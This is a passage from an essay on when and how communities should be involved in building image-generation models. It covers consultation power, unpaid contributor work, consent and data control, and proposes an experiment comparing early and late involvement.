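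They propose involving people at two further levels. Organisations in one field, such as patients' groups, could build shared data, rules and tests on top of the general model. The people affected by a specific use, such as the patients and staff of one hospital, could then decide whether and how to use the system. For images, cultural organisations in Kerala might maintain photographs and rubrics that any publisher could use to adapt a general model. Local teachers, who would know what the pictures were for, could then decide whether the results belong in a schoolbook. The workshop participants thought it essential to know the pictures' purpose.

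This is closer to the Kenyan participant's view than it first appears. The teachers would be involved after the general model had been built but before anyone had designed the schoolbook. They could still reject the whole idea, which gives them more power than most people who contribute to a training set.

But the proposal has gaps. Its examples are hypothetical, and an adapted model may keep the general model's biases. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an adapted model caused harm. Most importantly for images, many people use the general product directly. Someone who asks Gemini for a standard breakfast gets Google's default, which no publisher or teacher has had a chance to change. Local involvement can improve particular uses, but the developer still has to choose the default for everyone else.

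### Unpaid work and consultation without power

Involving communities early can take a lot of work. More than 170 people contributed to World Wide Dishes or acted as community ambassadors, and the project did not pay for submissions. Hall and colleagues found that social media posts attracted few contributors, so ambassadors approached friends and family one by one. Some ambassadors hesitated to ask people they knew to work for free. Ambassadors also ran help sessions, translated, and filled in forms for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online.

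Paying participants removes only part of their burden. *Going PLACES* reports average payments of $120 to $150 per person, made through the universities. Looking for harmful images was also distressing. The researchers paid for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. The Community Libraries project had contracts with its three organisations, but few communities have an organisation that can commit someone to three days' work a week for three months, as Thieme and colleagues required.

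Participants may also do all this work and change nothing. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of public participation by how much power they give people. On the middle rungs, officials inform people, consult them or let them advise, but keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people can negotiate or make decisions themselves. In extracts in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein warned that people who receive information late in planning have little chance to influence it. Arnstein also called consultation "a sham" if nothing else ensures that officials take people's concerns into account.

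Arnstein's warning about late information supports the Kenyan participant, but the ladder also shows why timing isn't enough. A company could involve a community early but on a low rung, by collecting its photographs before training and then ignoring everything its members said about them. A school that lets parents veto generated pictures involves them very late but gives them a real decision.

The projects also sit on different rungs for different decisions. In World Wide Dishes, ambassadors helped to redesign the form and some became co-authors, so they were partners in making the dataset, but they had no say over DALL-E 3. The PLACES students could define harm in their own terms, but the developers of the models they tested did not have to address it.

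### Consent, control and refusal

Some workshop participants worried that companies would extract cultural data and leave communities without control over it. Consent can help protect contributors, but only if they understand what they are signing. World Wide Dishes began with a long, university-approved consent form. Ambassadors said that contributors could translate it but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a short version and explained terms such as "cookies".

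A contributor's consent also doesn't cover everyone with an interest in a picture. Someone who finds a photograph through Google, as some SCoFT collectors did, can confirm that it shows a Nigerian wedding but can't give permission for the photographer or the couple. World Wide Dishes removed uploaded images if it could not verify their licences. By the end of April 2024 it had 372 images, of which contributors had supplied only 71. Strict rules on consent can therefore leave a model with fewer pictures of the cultures it already draws badly.

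Even if the photographer and everyone in a picture agree to its use, other members of their community may object. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address such shared interests. Under these principles, an Indigenous people would decide whether a company may train an image generator on pictures of its ceremonies, and should benefit if the company does. The principles don't settle who may speak for a people whose members disagree.

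Communities can also keep control of data after sharing it. Suresh and colleagues describe Ubuntu AI, an exploratory project in which African artists would license a shared collection of their work and be paid for its use. They also mention SILO, a technique that keeps sensitive material in a separate store that a model can draw on when it answers a request. Owners can later withdraw their material. World Wide Dishes is open, so anyone can use its data to test a model, but contributors have little control over who else uses it. PLACES published its prompts but reviews requests for access to the images.

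One workshop participant suggested that a model should refuse to depict a community if it lacks information about the community or permission to depict it. The two cases need different treatment. If the model lacks information, refusing is more honest than producing an inaccurate picture, but it doesn't help the Rohingya participant who wanted an accurate one. The developer should then ask whether Rohingya people would like to supply pictures.

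If a community has opted out, refusing to generate images of it respects its decision but may affect members who disagree. Someone who wants to illustrate a family story could find that the model won't draw their people because of a decision by an organisation they never joined. A narrower refusal, covering only a sacred object or a closed ceremony, would protect what matters most to the community and restrict its members less. But users could easily evade it by describing the object without naming it. Keeping the pictures out of the training data is more reliable, which is another reason to ask communities before a model is built.

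### What a comparison would need

None of these projects compared early with late involvement. SCoFT compared a model before and after training on community pictures, World Wide Dishes compared contributors' knowledge with Wikipedia's, and PLACES compared local testers with an online crowd. Each supports involving communities at one stage, but they can't show at which stage an extra hour of people's time would help most.

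A direct test could use one open model and randomly divide volunteers from the same community into three groups with equal pay and hours. One group would choose and caption training pictures. Another would criticise the model's images, and engineers would spend a fixed budget on repairs. The third would divide its time between the two, as the Kenyan participant wanted. Other members of the community would then rate new images without knowing which version made them.

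The answer probably depends on how much of the training data shows the community. A group that is almost absent from the data, such as the Rohingya, may gain most from supplying pictures, because criticism alone can't teach a model what their clothes look like. Irish evaluators, who objected to shamrocks and Guinness turning up everywhere, might achieve more by criticising the results, since there are presumably plenty of pictures of Ireland online.
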